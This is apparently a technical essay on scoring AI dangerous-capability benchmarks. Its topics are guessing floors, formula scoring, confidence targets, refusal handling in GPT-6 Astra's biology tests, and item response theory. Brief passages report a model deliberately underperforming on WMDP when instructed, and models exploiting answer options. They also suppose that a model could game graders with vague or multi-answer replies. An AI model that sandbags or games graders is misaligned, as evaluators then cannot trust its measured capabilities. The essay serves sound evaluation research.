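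The choice of floor matters most when an evaluator wants to show that a model lacks some knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology, then tested them on the four-option biology questions in WMDP. If cues alone could earn a model 35% on such a test, an evaluator who expected 25% from an ignorant model would wrongly conclude that some of the hazardous knowledge had survived. To counter such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues made two further sets from the WMDP questions, a "robust" multiple-choice subset and a set in cloze format. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the possible answers the model rates as the most likely continuation.

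### Reasoning models and elimination

Models that reason at length before answering have more opportunity to use multiple-choice options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 25 language models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning.

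Blind guessing accounts for some of the gain from seeing answer options, since a model that gets 60% without options would reach 70% by guessing among four options on the rest. Reasoning models tended to gain more than guessing alone would explain. Working out an answer and then choosing the closest option explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

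Models may also rule out options one by one, or try each in the problem to see which fits. Substituting each option into an equation is a valid way to solve it and takes some mathematical skill. But a person trying to rescue a failed virus culture doesn't have a list of four remedies that is certain to include the right one.

To make elimination less reliable, Raman and colleagues added "none of the above" as an option. On a four-option benchmark, it replaced the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest, so always choosing it would score no better than chance. When the right answer was missing, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none of the above" only 58% of the time. It rarely chose that option when the right answer was present, so the option had not simply distracted it.

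The study also suggests an easy remedy, which is to have the model reason about the question before showing it the options. With this method, multiple-choice scores were a good guide to performance on open-ended questions. This works only if the model can't reason again after seeing the options, but many reasoning models do so by default.

### Open-ended answers and their graders

Removing the answer options gets rid of both blind guesses and cues. OpenAI did this with 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse, and asked for short written answers instead. OpenAI considers this format harder and more realistic. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, describes what happened when someone followed it, and asks how to fix it.

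Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the open-ended test. OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score of 54% as its threshold, and Astra fell short with 41.36%. The open format alone can't explain this result, because Astra exceeded the corresponding threshold on TroubleshootingBench, another short-answer test. It scored 48.44% there, and the threshold, based on 12 experts, was 36.4%. TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that are not available online, so its questions were not easier to look up.

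The drawback of open-ended answers is that they need a grader. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second language model receives the correct answer and checks whether the tested model's response means the same thing. This is usually easier than judging whether the response is correct without a reference answer.

They compared several methods on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose answers software can check. They measured each method's agreement with the software's verdicts using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

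| Way of scoring the model | Agreement with the true verdicts (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, small grader (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Large grader without the correct answer (671 billion parameters) | 0.72 |
| One yes/no query per option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze | 0.07 |

In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were cases where a model got credit for an answer it couldn't produce itself. Yes/no queries put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but they often gave credit for different questions. A format can therefore get the average roughly right and still mislead an evaluator about which problems a model can solve.

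The poor result for cloze raises some doubt about using it to deal with cues, as O'Brien and colleagues did. But cloze doesn't let a model work through a mathematics problem, and that limitation should matter less for questions that test recall of biological facts.

Answer matching doesn't suit every question, because many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options and others have several correct answers. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single, sufficiently specific answer, they lost more than half of their data, and the remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. Models scored more than 20% lower on the remaining questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, than they did with multiple choice. Human graders checked 800 responses from this benchmark and MMLU-Pro, and recent models used as graders agreed with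 them about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

With open-ended questions, the grader's mistakes set the guessing floor. If a grader passes 5% of wrong answers, a model that knows nothing will score about 5%. A model that learns which answers the grader tends to pass could score higher, for example by answering vaguely or listing several possible answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test how well their matchers resist this. One defence is to specify what an answer must not contain. The grading rubric for SecureBio's World Class Biology, a test of 96 open-ended questions about rare expert knowledge, has both "must-have" and "must-not-have" criteria. An answer that lists every plausible cause of a failed experiment could then lose credit for the wrong ones.

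### Asking again with altered options

Evaluators who want to keep a multiple-choice test can ask each question several times, changing the options each time. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) shuffle the options, replace wrong answers with "none of the above", and pair the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. This produces 26 versions of a five-option question, and a blind guesser has less than a one in ten trillion chance of getting them all right.

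They combine the results into a score called consistency-rebalanced accuracy, or CoRA. Let A be the model's accuracy on the original questions, and F the share of questions it gets right in every version. The consistency index and the final score are

CI = 1 − (A − F)

CoRA = A × CI.

If the model gets every version right whenever it gets the original right, then A = F and its score stays the same. The more its correct answers depend on the particular set of options, the lower its CoRA.

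On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.85 and answered 73% of questions correctly in every version, which gave it a CoRA of 0.74. MedLlama3, a small medical model, had an accuracy of 0.74, but it was right in every version for only 18% of questions, and its CoRA was 0.32. Apart from GPT-4o, Cavalin and colleagues tested only models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how consistent today's strongest models are.

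CoRA doesn't remove the guessing floor, though. A blind guesser on four-option questions has A = 0.25 and F close to zero, so its CoRA is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. The formula can even rank a knowledgeable model below that guesser. A model that got 90% of the original questions right, but always got at least one of the other versions wrong, would have a CoRA of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An evaluator mainly concerned about guessing would do better to report A and F separately, because a blind guesser's F is close to zero.

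F has weaknesses of its own. It is very strict. If a model got each version right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 26 right for only 59% of questions. F also can't detect most cues in the right answer, such as its length, because the answer's wording stays the same in every version.

### Human baselines in the same format

A human score is a useful comparison only if the people took the test in the same format as the model. The experts averaged 22.1% on the virology test, less than the 25% expected from blind guessing on four-option questions. If an evaluator converted the test to four-option questions but kept the old human baseline, a model that guessed blindly would appear to outperform the average virologist.

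*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that companies sometimes report on the same benchmark differently, giving variations of the virology test as its example. A published score therefore needs to come with a description of the format, including the number of answer options and whether partly correct answers earned credit.

For VisFactor, Yuan and colleagues had 31 university students answer a sample of the questions on the same digital test, with the same instructions and scoring rules as the models. The students averaged 78.8%, while GPT-5.5, the best of the 39 models tested, scored 55.9%. Because the students also had to get every question in a group right, the strict scoring can't by itself explain why the models did worse.

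The people and the model should also answer the same questions, which is harder to arrange when experts are scarce. SecureBio says its experts often answer only some of the questions in a test. On World Class Biology, only one expert outscored the pre-release version of GPT-5.5, and that person had answered two questions, both in their own field.

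## Correcting scores for guesses, blanks and refusals

Long before AI evaluators had to deal with lucky guesses, schools and testing companies had a standard correction called the formula score, which subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. It is easy to calculate for an AI model, but it treats every wrong answer as a blind guess. It also doesn't settle how to treat refusals that a developer trained into the model. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, whether GPT-6 Astra exceeds the threshold depends on how evaluators treat refusals.

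### Deriving the formula

Suppose that each question has C options, and that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all of them. On average, one guess in C will be right and the other C − 1 will be wrong. Every C − 1 wrong answers therefore imply one lucky right answer. If the test-taker has R right answers and W wrong ones, about W/(C − 1) of the right answers were luck, and subtracting them gives

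formula score = R − W/(C − 1).

Blanks count as zero, because someone who doesn't answer can't have guessed.

Frary's 1988 teaching guide, *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, works through an example in which a test-taker answers 25 of 50 five-option questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank. The 12 wrong answers imply 15 guesses, 3 of them right, so the formula score is 25 − 12/4 = 22. Someone who knows nothing and guesses on all 40 questions of a four-option test would on average get 10 right and 30 wrong, for a formula score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

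If the number of options, C, varies, the evaluator can score each question separately, with 1 for a right answer, −1/(C − 1) for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. This can separate models with the same number of right answers. Suppose a test has ten questions with two options and ten with ten options, and two models each get 12 right. Model A gets 9 of the two-option questions and 3 of the others, for a formula score of (9 − 1) + (3 − 7/9) ≈ 10.2. Model B gets 6 of each kind and scores (6 − 4) + (6 − 4/9) ≈ 7.6. B scores lower because its four errors on two-option questions imply about four lucky successes there, compared with about one for A.

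### What the correction leaves unchanged

AI models rarely leave a question blank unless the prompt invites them to. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked models factual questions with no instructions about uncertainty. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of them and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 99.9%. When a model answers everything, the number of wrong answers is just the number of questions minus the number of right ones, and the formula becomes

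corrected score = (C × accuracy − 1)/(C − 1).

With four options, the correction changes an accuracy of 25% to 0% and 70% to 60%, and leaves 100% unchanged. It only stretches the scale, so the models' ranking stays the same.

The correction also increases a score's standard error. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With four options per question, its corrected score is 60%, with a standard error of about 6.1 points, because the formula multiplies the error by C/(C − 1), or 4/3. With two options, the standard error doubles. The gap between two models' scores grows by the same factor, so the correction doesn't change how certain a comparison is.

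Evaluators need to convert their thresholds along with the scores. If they set a threshold of 70% on a four-option test and then correct only the model's score, the model will need 77.5% raw accuracy to pass. Evaluators are then more likely to miss a capability, and readers could not detect the mistake from the published score.

Formula scoring can't remove one model's good luck either. A model that guesses blindly on 60 four-option questions will get 15 right on average, but about 3% of the time it will get 22 or more. With 22 right and 38 wrong, its formula score would be 22 − 38/3 ≈ 9.3, or 16% of the maximum, from guessing alone. Frary warns that people often believe the correction eliminates such gains and therefore trust the scores too much.

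The correction is more useful for comparing tests with different formats. An accuracy of 40% becomes a corrected score of 20% with four options and 33% with ten, so the ten-option result is better evidence of knowledge. If cues in the options raise the guessing floor above 1/C, the evaluator can measure the floor, g, and calculate the corrected score as (accuracy − g)/(1 − g).

### Wrong answers that aren't blind guesses

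People who can't answer a question can often rule out some of the options. Frary considers a test-taker who can eliminate one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three. On average, this person gets 5 right and 10 wrong, and earns 5 − 10/3 ≈ 1.67 points. Someone who can eliminate two of five options on each of 24 questions and guesses among the other three averages 4 points.

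Those points reward real knowledge, but of a kind that may be useless without a list of options. Frary therefore warns against treating a formula score as an estimate of how someone would do on a fill-in-the-blank test. People can also recognise answers they couldn't have produced, and no formula can predict how often this happens.

Confident errors have the opposite effect. A model might know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and firmly believe a wrong answer on each of the other 40. It never guesses, but the formula still subtracts 40/3 points for lucky guesses and gives it a score of 47%. This is the more dangerous mistake for a safety threshold, because it makes the model seem less capable than it is.

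Some wrong answers might be deliberate. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Applying the formula to both scores would increase the drop from 16 points to 21, because it would treat the deliberate errors as a sign of more guessing.

Evaluators can partly check the blind-guess assumption by repeating the questions with the options reordered. A model that is guessing should spread its answers across the options, while one that has learned a wrong answer should keep choosing it. If most errors are learned wrong answers, it's better to report the uncorrected score with the guessing floor next to it.

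### From exam penalties to confidence targets

Early formula-scored exams came with instructions not to guess when unsure. In 1967, the psychometrician Frederick Davis pointed out that this was unfair, because people who ignored the instructions and guessed after ruling out an option or two got higher scores than equally able people who obeyed and left blanks. Davis proposed telling test-takers to answer if they could eliminate an option or had a hunch, and to leave a blank only if they would be guessing wildly.

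Better instructions did not fully solve the problem. Frary reports that some people still believed guessing at random would lower their score. In several studies, people who went back to questions they had left blank got more right than chance would predict. A formula score therefore partly measured how willing people were to take risks. Research had also found no consistent advantage for formula scoring over counting right answers.

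In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), Budescu and Bar-Hillel showed that for someone who wants the highest expected score, answering is never worse than leaving a blank. They recommended counting only right answers. The SAT, the US college admissions test, removed its quarter-point penalty for wrong answers in 2016.

Around the time exams were dropping penalties for wrong answers, AI researchers were building benchmarks without them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that could give any credit for answering "I don't know". On the other nine, a blank and an error both score zero, so a model can only gain by guessing. They argue that this encourages developers to build models that state falsehoods with confidence.

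*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When the prompt explained how errors would count, GPT-5 mini scored higher.

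The remedy they propose is a confidence target, t, which the evaluator states in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model maximizes its expected score by following the instruction. An equivalent version gives t points for abstaining and nothing for an error.

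Formula scoring is the special case where t = 1/C, since the penalty is then (1/C)/(1 − 1/C) = 1/(C − 1). A blind guess then scores zero on average, but formula scoring still rewards a guess between two remaining options. Higher targets discourage those guesses too.

| Confidence target | Cost of an error | Expected score from a guess between two options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | +0.50 |
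| 0.25 (formula score with four options) | 1/3 | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. Evaluators who copy the printed penalty would set a target of 0.67 instead.

For a dangerous-capability test, the target could reflect the threat. If following a wrong protocol sets a novice back three times as much as following a right one helps them, the matching target is 0.75. An attacker who can freely check each attempt loses nothing from an error, so the target should be zero and the model should answer every question.

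### Whether models follow the stated rule

Confidence targets work as intended only if models adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. According to a summary in Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), all four models abstained more often as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, they abstained too little, or on the wrong questions, and each scored worse than a model that never answered.

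Moon ran a more detailed experiment on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used the rule from the 2026 paper, with three different targets. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
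|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and the added line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 points, while changing the target had little effect. With the rule alone, the models abstained slightly less when the target was higher, though the rule requires the opposite. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were carefully following the rule.

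Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave each model its own answer and the probability that the answer was right, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract.

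Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the added line in the prompt, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by less than 5 points. These models are much weaker than today's best, and the four frontier models did respond to the target. Still, the results are a good reason to vary the target before treating a model's blanks as a measure of its uncertainty.

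Training can help models follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with three earlier methods barely changed.

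He and colleagues traced one earlier failure to a step in a common training algorithm. The algorithm has a model answer the same question several times, then compares the rewards within that group and divides them by their standard deviation. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so an error penalized 9 points has the same effect on training as one penalized 1 point. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable.

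Even so, 81% accuracy is well short of a 90% target. The model did worst on SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of SimpleQA questions, where its accuracy fell short of the targets by 38 points on average. It got less than 5% of these questions right when it had to answer. A model that knows very little about a subject may also be poor at recognising which of its answers are right.

Alternatively, the evaluator can apply the target. Moon had the models answer every question, then asked them in a separate conversation whether each answer was true. Moon adjusted the confidence scores using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose adjusted scores exceeded the target. This kept 46% of answers at a target of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon made the adjustment with one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the result at 0.75 was worse than abstaining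 on everything. In a related experiment, 100 labelled questions were too few for the method to beat abstaining on everything. 200 were enough, but many dangerous-capability tests don't have that many to spare.

### Blanks can conceal knowledge

Inviting a model to abstain can make it seem much less capable. Zong and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, then had them give a best guess on every question they had skipped. GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions at first, and 78% of those answers were right. Counting blanks as wrong would have given it a score of about 23%. With the forced guesses included, it got about 48% right, so the instruction had led it to withhold more than half of the right answers it could give.

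Given the same instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, and a small Llama model answered 0.2%. These differences partly reflect how cautious each model is, much as formula scores partly measured how willing people were to take risks.

Scores can also depend on how evaluators detect blanks. One model that Moon tested abstained on 20% of questions according to a grader that judged the content of each reply, but on only 1% according to a simpler rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. Formula scoring lowers a model's score for replies counted as wrong answers, but not for those counted as blanks.

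For most capability thresholds, evaluators should therefore require an answer to every question. They can ask separately for the model's confidence, or use the two-stage method from Zong and colleagues, which records both the questions the model chose to answer and those it could answer. Neither method helps when a model refuses to answer because the subject is dangerous.

### Refusals in a test of tacit knowledge

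OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Some answers are known mainly to people who work in the field, and others mainly to people who have tried a particular protocol. The questions cover all five stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI has never published them. The threshold is 80%, based on how often the experts' most common answer was right.

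GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI also counted refusals and "safe completions" that did not fully answer the question as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. If the model took the test once, these percentages imply that it got 38 questions right, refused or did not fully answer 16, and got 6 wrong. If OpenAI averaged several runs, these counts are averages too.

The 16 refusals (counting safe completions as refusals) can be scored in several ways.

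| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score | Above 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 38/60 | 63% | No |
| Blanks in a formula score | (38 − 6/3)/60 | 60% | No |
| Blind guesses | (38 + 16/4)/60 | 70% | No |
| Left out | 38/44 | 86% | Yes |
| Left out, with formula scoring | (38 − 6/3)/44 | 82% | Yes |
| Correct answers | 54/60 | 90% | Yes |

Correcting for guesses changes the score by 3 to 5 points here, because Astra made only six errors. How refusals are scored changes it by up to 27 points and determines the result.

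Astra needed 48 right answers to reach 80%, 10 more than it gave, so it would have had to answer at least 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. Counting refusals as wrong assumes it would have gotten none of them right, and treating them as blind guesses assumes 4. Leaving them out assumes it would have done as well on them as on the other questions, which means about 14 right.

If Astra had guessed blindly on the refused questions, it would have got 10 or more right only about once in 600 times. But it got 86% of the other questions right, so it probably knew something about these too. It needed only 63% on the refused questions to reach the threshold, considerably less than it scored on the others. Astra's ability is therefore more likely than not to exceed 80%, unless the refused questions were much harder. They may well have been, since the questions that trigger a refusal could also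 be the most specialised. The sample is also small. With 38 right out of 44, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy on questions like those it answered runs from about 73% to 94%.

OpenAI reported both scores for its three other tests of the same biological threshold.

| Test | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
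| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Only the tacit-knowledge result depends on the treatment of refusals. OpenAI concluded that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds and treated it as High capability as a precaution. If refusals were counted as wrong, Astra would have exceeded two. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may have become too easy to show differences between strong models.

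### Why an upper bound can mislead

OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, which is reasonable for ruling out a dangerous ability. If a model stays below the threshold even when every refusal counts as correct, as Astra did on ProtocolQA, refusals can't be the reason it fell short.

An upper bound above the threshold is much weaker evidence. A model that knew nothing and refused every question would score 100%. The adjusted score can also rise between models only because the developer made the newer one more cautious. OpenAI says Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside commentary, likewise describes the few large jumps as probable artifacts of the adjustment.

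SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of its scores and reported 57.8% for a pre-release version on its virology test. If the gap between OpenAI's two virology scores equals the share of questions refused, leaving out refusals would give OpenAI's version 55.78/(100 − 7.33) × 100 ≈ 60.2%. All of these scores are far above the 31% threshold, but someone comparing the two organisations' scores could mistake a difference in method for a difference in ability.

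Leaving refusals out of the score makes models easier to compare, because greater caution doesn't automatically raise the score. But the score can still be misleading when a model refuses many questions. For example, a model that answers only five questions and gets all five right scores 100%. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of refusals along with the score.

### Correcting the expert baseline

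If an evaluator corrects Astra's score for guessing, it seems fair to correct the experts' score too. Their 80% means 48 right answers out of 60. If the other 12 were wrong, their formula score is 48 − 12/3 = 44, or 73%.

Using the corrected threshold wouldn't change any of Astra's results. With formula scoring, Astra would still fail at 60% if refusals counted as blanks, and pass at 82% if they were left out. But the second score is less than 2 points above the uncorrected threshold. With one more error in place of a right answer, Astra's corrected score would have been (37 − 7/3)/44 ≈ 79%, which is below the uncorrected threshold of 80% but well above the corrected one of 73%. An evaluator who corrected the model's score but not the threshold would then have reported a failure only because the two were on different scales.

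Another reason not to correct this baseline is that the formula would subtract points for luck the experts didn't have. Experts' blind guesses scatter across the four options, so if several others know the right answer, it will still be the most common choice. A wrong consensus is more likely to come from a shared mistake than from an unlucky guess. The simplest fair comparison here uses uncorrected scores for both the experts and the model, and reports the refusals separately.

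### Getting answers to the refused questions

Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which developers call a helpful-only model, is better than choosing how to score refusals. For its tests of the Critical biological threshold, OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only model in areas where it has trained its standard models to refuse.

The helpful-only version doesn't always do better than the standard model. It scored 0.35 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, where the standard model scored 0.40. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, it scored 0.45 to the standard model's 0.42. Differences this small could be due to chance, or training could have affected the two versions' abilities as well as their willingness to answer. OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores for the protein test, which is a sensible precaution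 when the aim is to find out what the model could do.

For the tacit-knowledge test, an evaluator could give a helpful-only model all 60 questions and separately score the 16 that the standard model refused. Ten or more right answers on those 16 would support OpenAI's conclusion that Astra exceeds the threshold. If the model got only four or five right, the 90% score would be largely due to the scoring rule.

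When no helpful-only version is available, evaluators can at least separate outright refusals from safe completions. A safe completion might contain most of the answer or be a vague reply from a model that didn't know it. OpenAI uses automated probes to identify refusals, and each wrong answer that a probe mistakes for a refusal raises the adjusted score on this test by 1.7 points. People could check 16 replies in much less time than it takes to write the 60 questions.

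## Estimating guessing with item response theory

Formula scoring subtracts the same amount for a wrong answer whether the question was easy or hard, and it ignores which questions the model got right. But if a model fails the easiest questions on a test and passes one of the hardest, that success was probably luck. Item response theory (IRT) can account for this because it estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. Some versions also estimate how often someone who knows nothing would get a question right. Exam boards have used IRT for decades, including for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test.

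### From one parameter to three

The simplest IRT model has one number for each test-taker, the ability θ (theta), and one for each item, the difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where exp(x) means e to the power x. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. Psychometricians call this the one-parameter model, or the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The units have no meaning outside the test. Analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

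The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Discrimination, written *a*, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. For a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance of success is 82% if *a* = 1.5 but only 62% if *a* = 0.5. If *a* is close to zero, the item provides almost no information about ability. If *a* is negative, stronger test-takers fail the item more often than weaker ones, and the answer key may well be wrong. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recommends IRT for removing bad questions, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to existing benchmarks.

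The three-parameter model adds the guessing parameter, c, which is the probability that a test-taker of very low ability gets the item right:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

As ability falls, P now levels off at c instead of dropping to zero. For a question with four equally tempting options, c should be about 0.25. The difficulty b is then the ability at which P is halfway between c and 1, which is 62.5% in this example.

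The formula can be read as describing a test-taker who either knows the answer or guesses. The chance of knowing is K = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), and a guess is correct with probability c. The total chance of a right answer is therefore K + (1 − K)c, which equals the P above. On this reading, the share of right answers that reflect knowledge is K/P. The table gives the results for an item with c = 0.25 and a = 1.5.

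| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of knowing (K) | Chance of a right answer (P) | Right answers that reflect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 17% |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 47% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 99% |

The last column depends on the know-or-guess reading. Suppose instead that a cue gives the answer away on a quarter of attempts, and knowledge matters only on the other three-quarters. The formula for P is the same, but knowledge accounts for only 12% of right answers at −2 and 71% at +1. Both readings predict the same scores, so collecting more right-or-wrong data cannot show which is correct.

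### How fitting discounts a surprising success

Fitting an IRT model means searching for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed results most probable. Suppose the item parameters are already known, and an evaluator is unsure whether an AI model's ability is 2 units below the difficulty of the items in the table or 1 unit above it. The model would get such an item right 86% of the time at the higher ability and 29% of the time at the lower one, so a right answer is about three times as likely at the higher ability. If c were zero, the chances would be 82% and 5%, and a right answer would be 17 times as likely at the higher ability.

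A wrong answer is about five times as likely to come from the weaker model as from the stronger one, whether or not the formula includes guessing. If the AI model gets one item right and another wrong, that result is about three times as likely at the higher ability when the analysis omits c, but nearly twice as likely at the lower ability when it includes c.

The Rasch model doesn't discount surprising successes. When everyone answers the same items, the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers, so seven right answers on the easiest items earn the same estimate as seven on the hardest. The two-parameter model gives more weight to items with high discrimination, but its estimate also doesn't depend on whether a success was surprising. An IRT model needs to include the guessing parameter c to discount luck.

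The discount can also hide a real ability. IRT models usually assume that one ability explains performance on the whole test. A small model trained heavily on virology might fail easy questions in other subjects and pass the hardest ones about viruses. The three-parameter model would attribute many of those successes to guessing, even though they are the ones that matter for a biological threshold. Before accepting the discount, an evaluator could rerun the surprising items to see whether the successes recur.

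### Why the guessing parameter is hard to estimate

The curve comes close to c only when ability is far below difficulty, so nearly all the information about c comes from weak test-takers. If ten of them try an item with c = 0.25, the standard error of their success rate is about 14 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a thousand. Exam boards can collect thousands of answers to an item, but AI evaluators rarely have so many models to test. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) had 26 AI systems for 228 software tasks.

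Without weak test-takers, changes in a and b can make up for a wrong value of c. For example, an item with c = 0.25, a = 1.5 and b = 0 has nearly the same chance of success as one with c = 0, a = 1.4 and b = −0.37 at every ability from 0 upwards, with a difference of less than 1.5 percentage points. At an ability of −2, however, the chance is 29% on the first item and 9% on the second. An evaluator who had tested only strong models could hardly tell whether guessing played any part.

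Analysts often fix c at 1/C, where C is the number of options, or add an assumption that keeps it near a plausible value. This makes the fit more stable, but the estimate of c then partly reflects what the analyst assumed. For a test with few models, it's safer to measure the floor separately with an options-only test, then fit the data with c at zero, at 1/C and at the measured floor. If the conclusion about a threshold differs between these fits, the right-or-wrong data aren't enough to decide it.

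### The dispute over what c means

The statistician Allan Birnbaum set out the three-parameter model in 1968, in chapters of *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, a textbook by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick. In 1974, Lord noted that estimates of c were usually below 1/C. He explained that skilled question writers produce wrong options that attract people who know a little. These people do worse than they would by guessing at random, so c measures the weakest test-takers' success rate on the item, which may differ from the success rate of a blind guess.

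Followers of Rasch don't model guessing. They treat it as random noise that won't change the ranking of test-takers if the test has enough items. That may be good enough for ranking students, but a safety threshold requires an estimate of what one model can do, and guessing that raises every weak model's score by 25 points would make that estimate too high.

Ernesto San Martín, Guido del Pino and Paul De Boeck, in *IRT Models for Ability-Based Guessing* (2006), challenged the assumption that everyone who doesn't know an answer guesses equally well. In their model, the chance that a guess succeeds is

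g = 1/(1 + exp(−(αθ + γ))),

where γ (gamma) sets the item's basic guessing rate and α (alpha) determines how much ability helps. If α is zero, everyone guesses equally well, as in the three-parameter model. With α = 0.5 and γ = −1.1, a guess succeeds 11% of the time at an ability of −2, 25% at 0 and 48% at +2. The able guesser resembles the chemist who can rule out two of four reagents. A single c can't describe both people, and an analysis that uses one will credit some of the chemist's good guesses to knowledge of the answer.

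In *On Interpreting the Model Parameters for the Three Parameter Logistic Model* (2009), Gunter Maris and Timo Bechger found a problem that a larger sample can't solve. If all items have the same discrimination, different sets of abilities, difficulties and guessing parameters can predict exactly the same results. The algebra is simplest with a = 1. Let u = exp(θ) and v = exp(b), so that

P = (u + cv)/(u + v).

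Adding a constant k to every test-taker's u, subtracting k from every item's v, and replacing each c with (cv − k)/(v − k) leaves every P unchanged. k can be any positive number that keeps all the new guessing parameters at zero or above.

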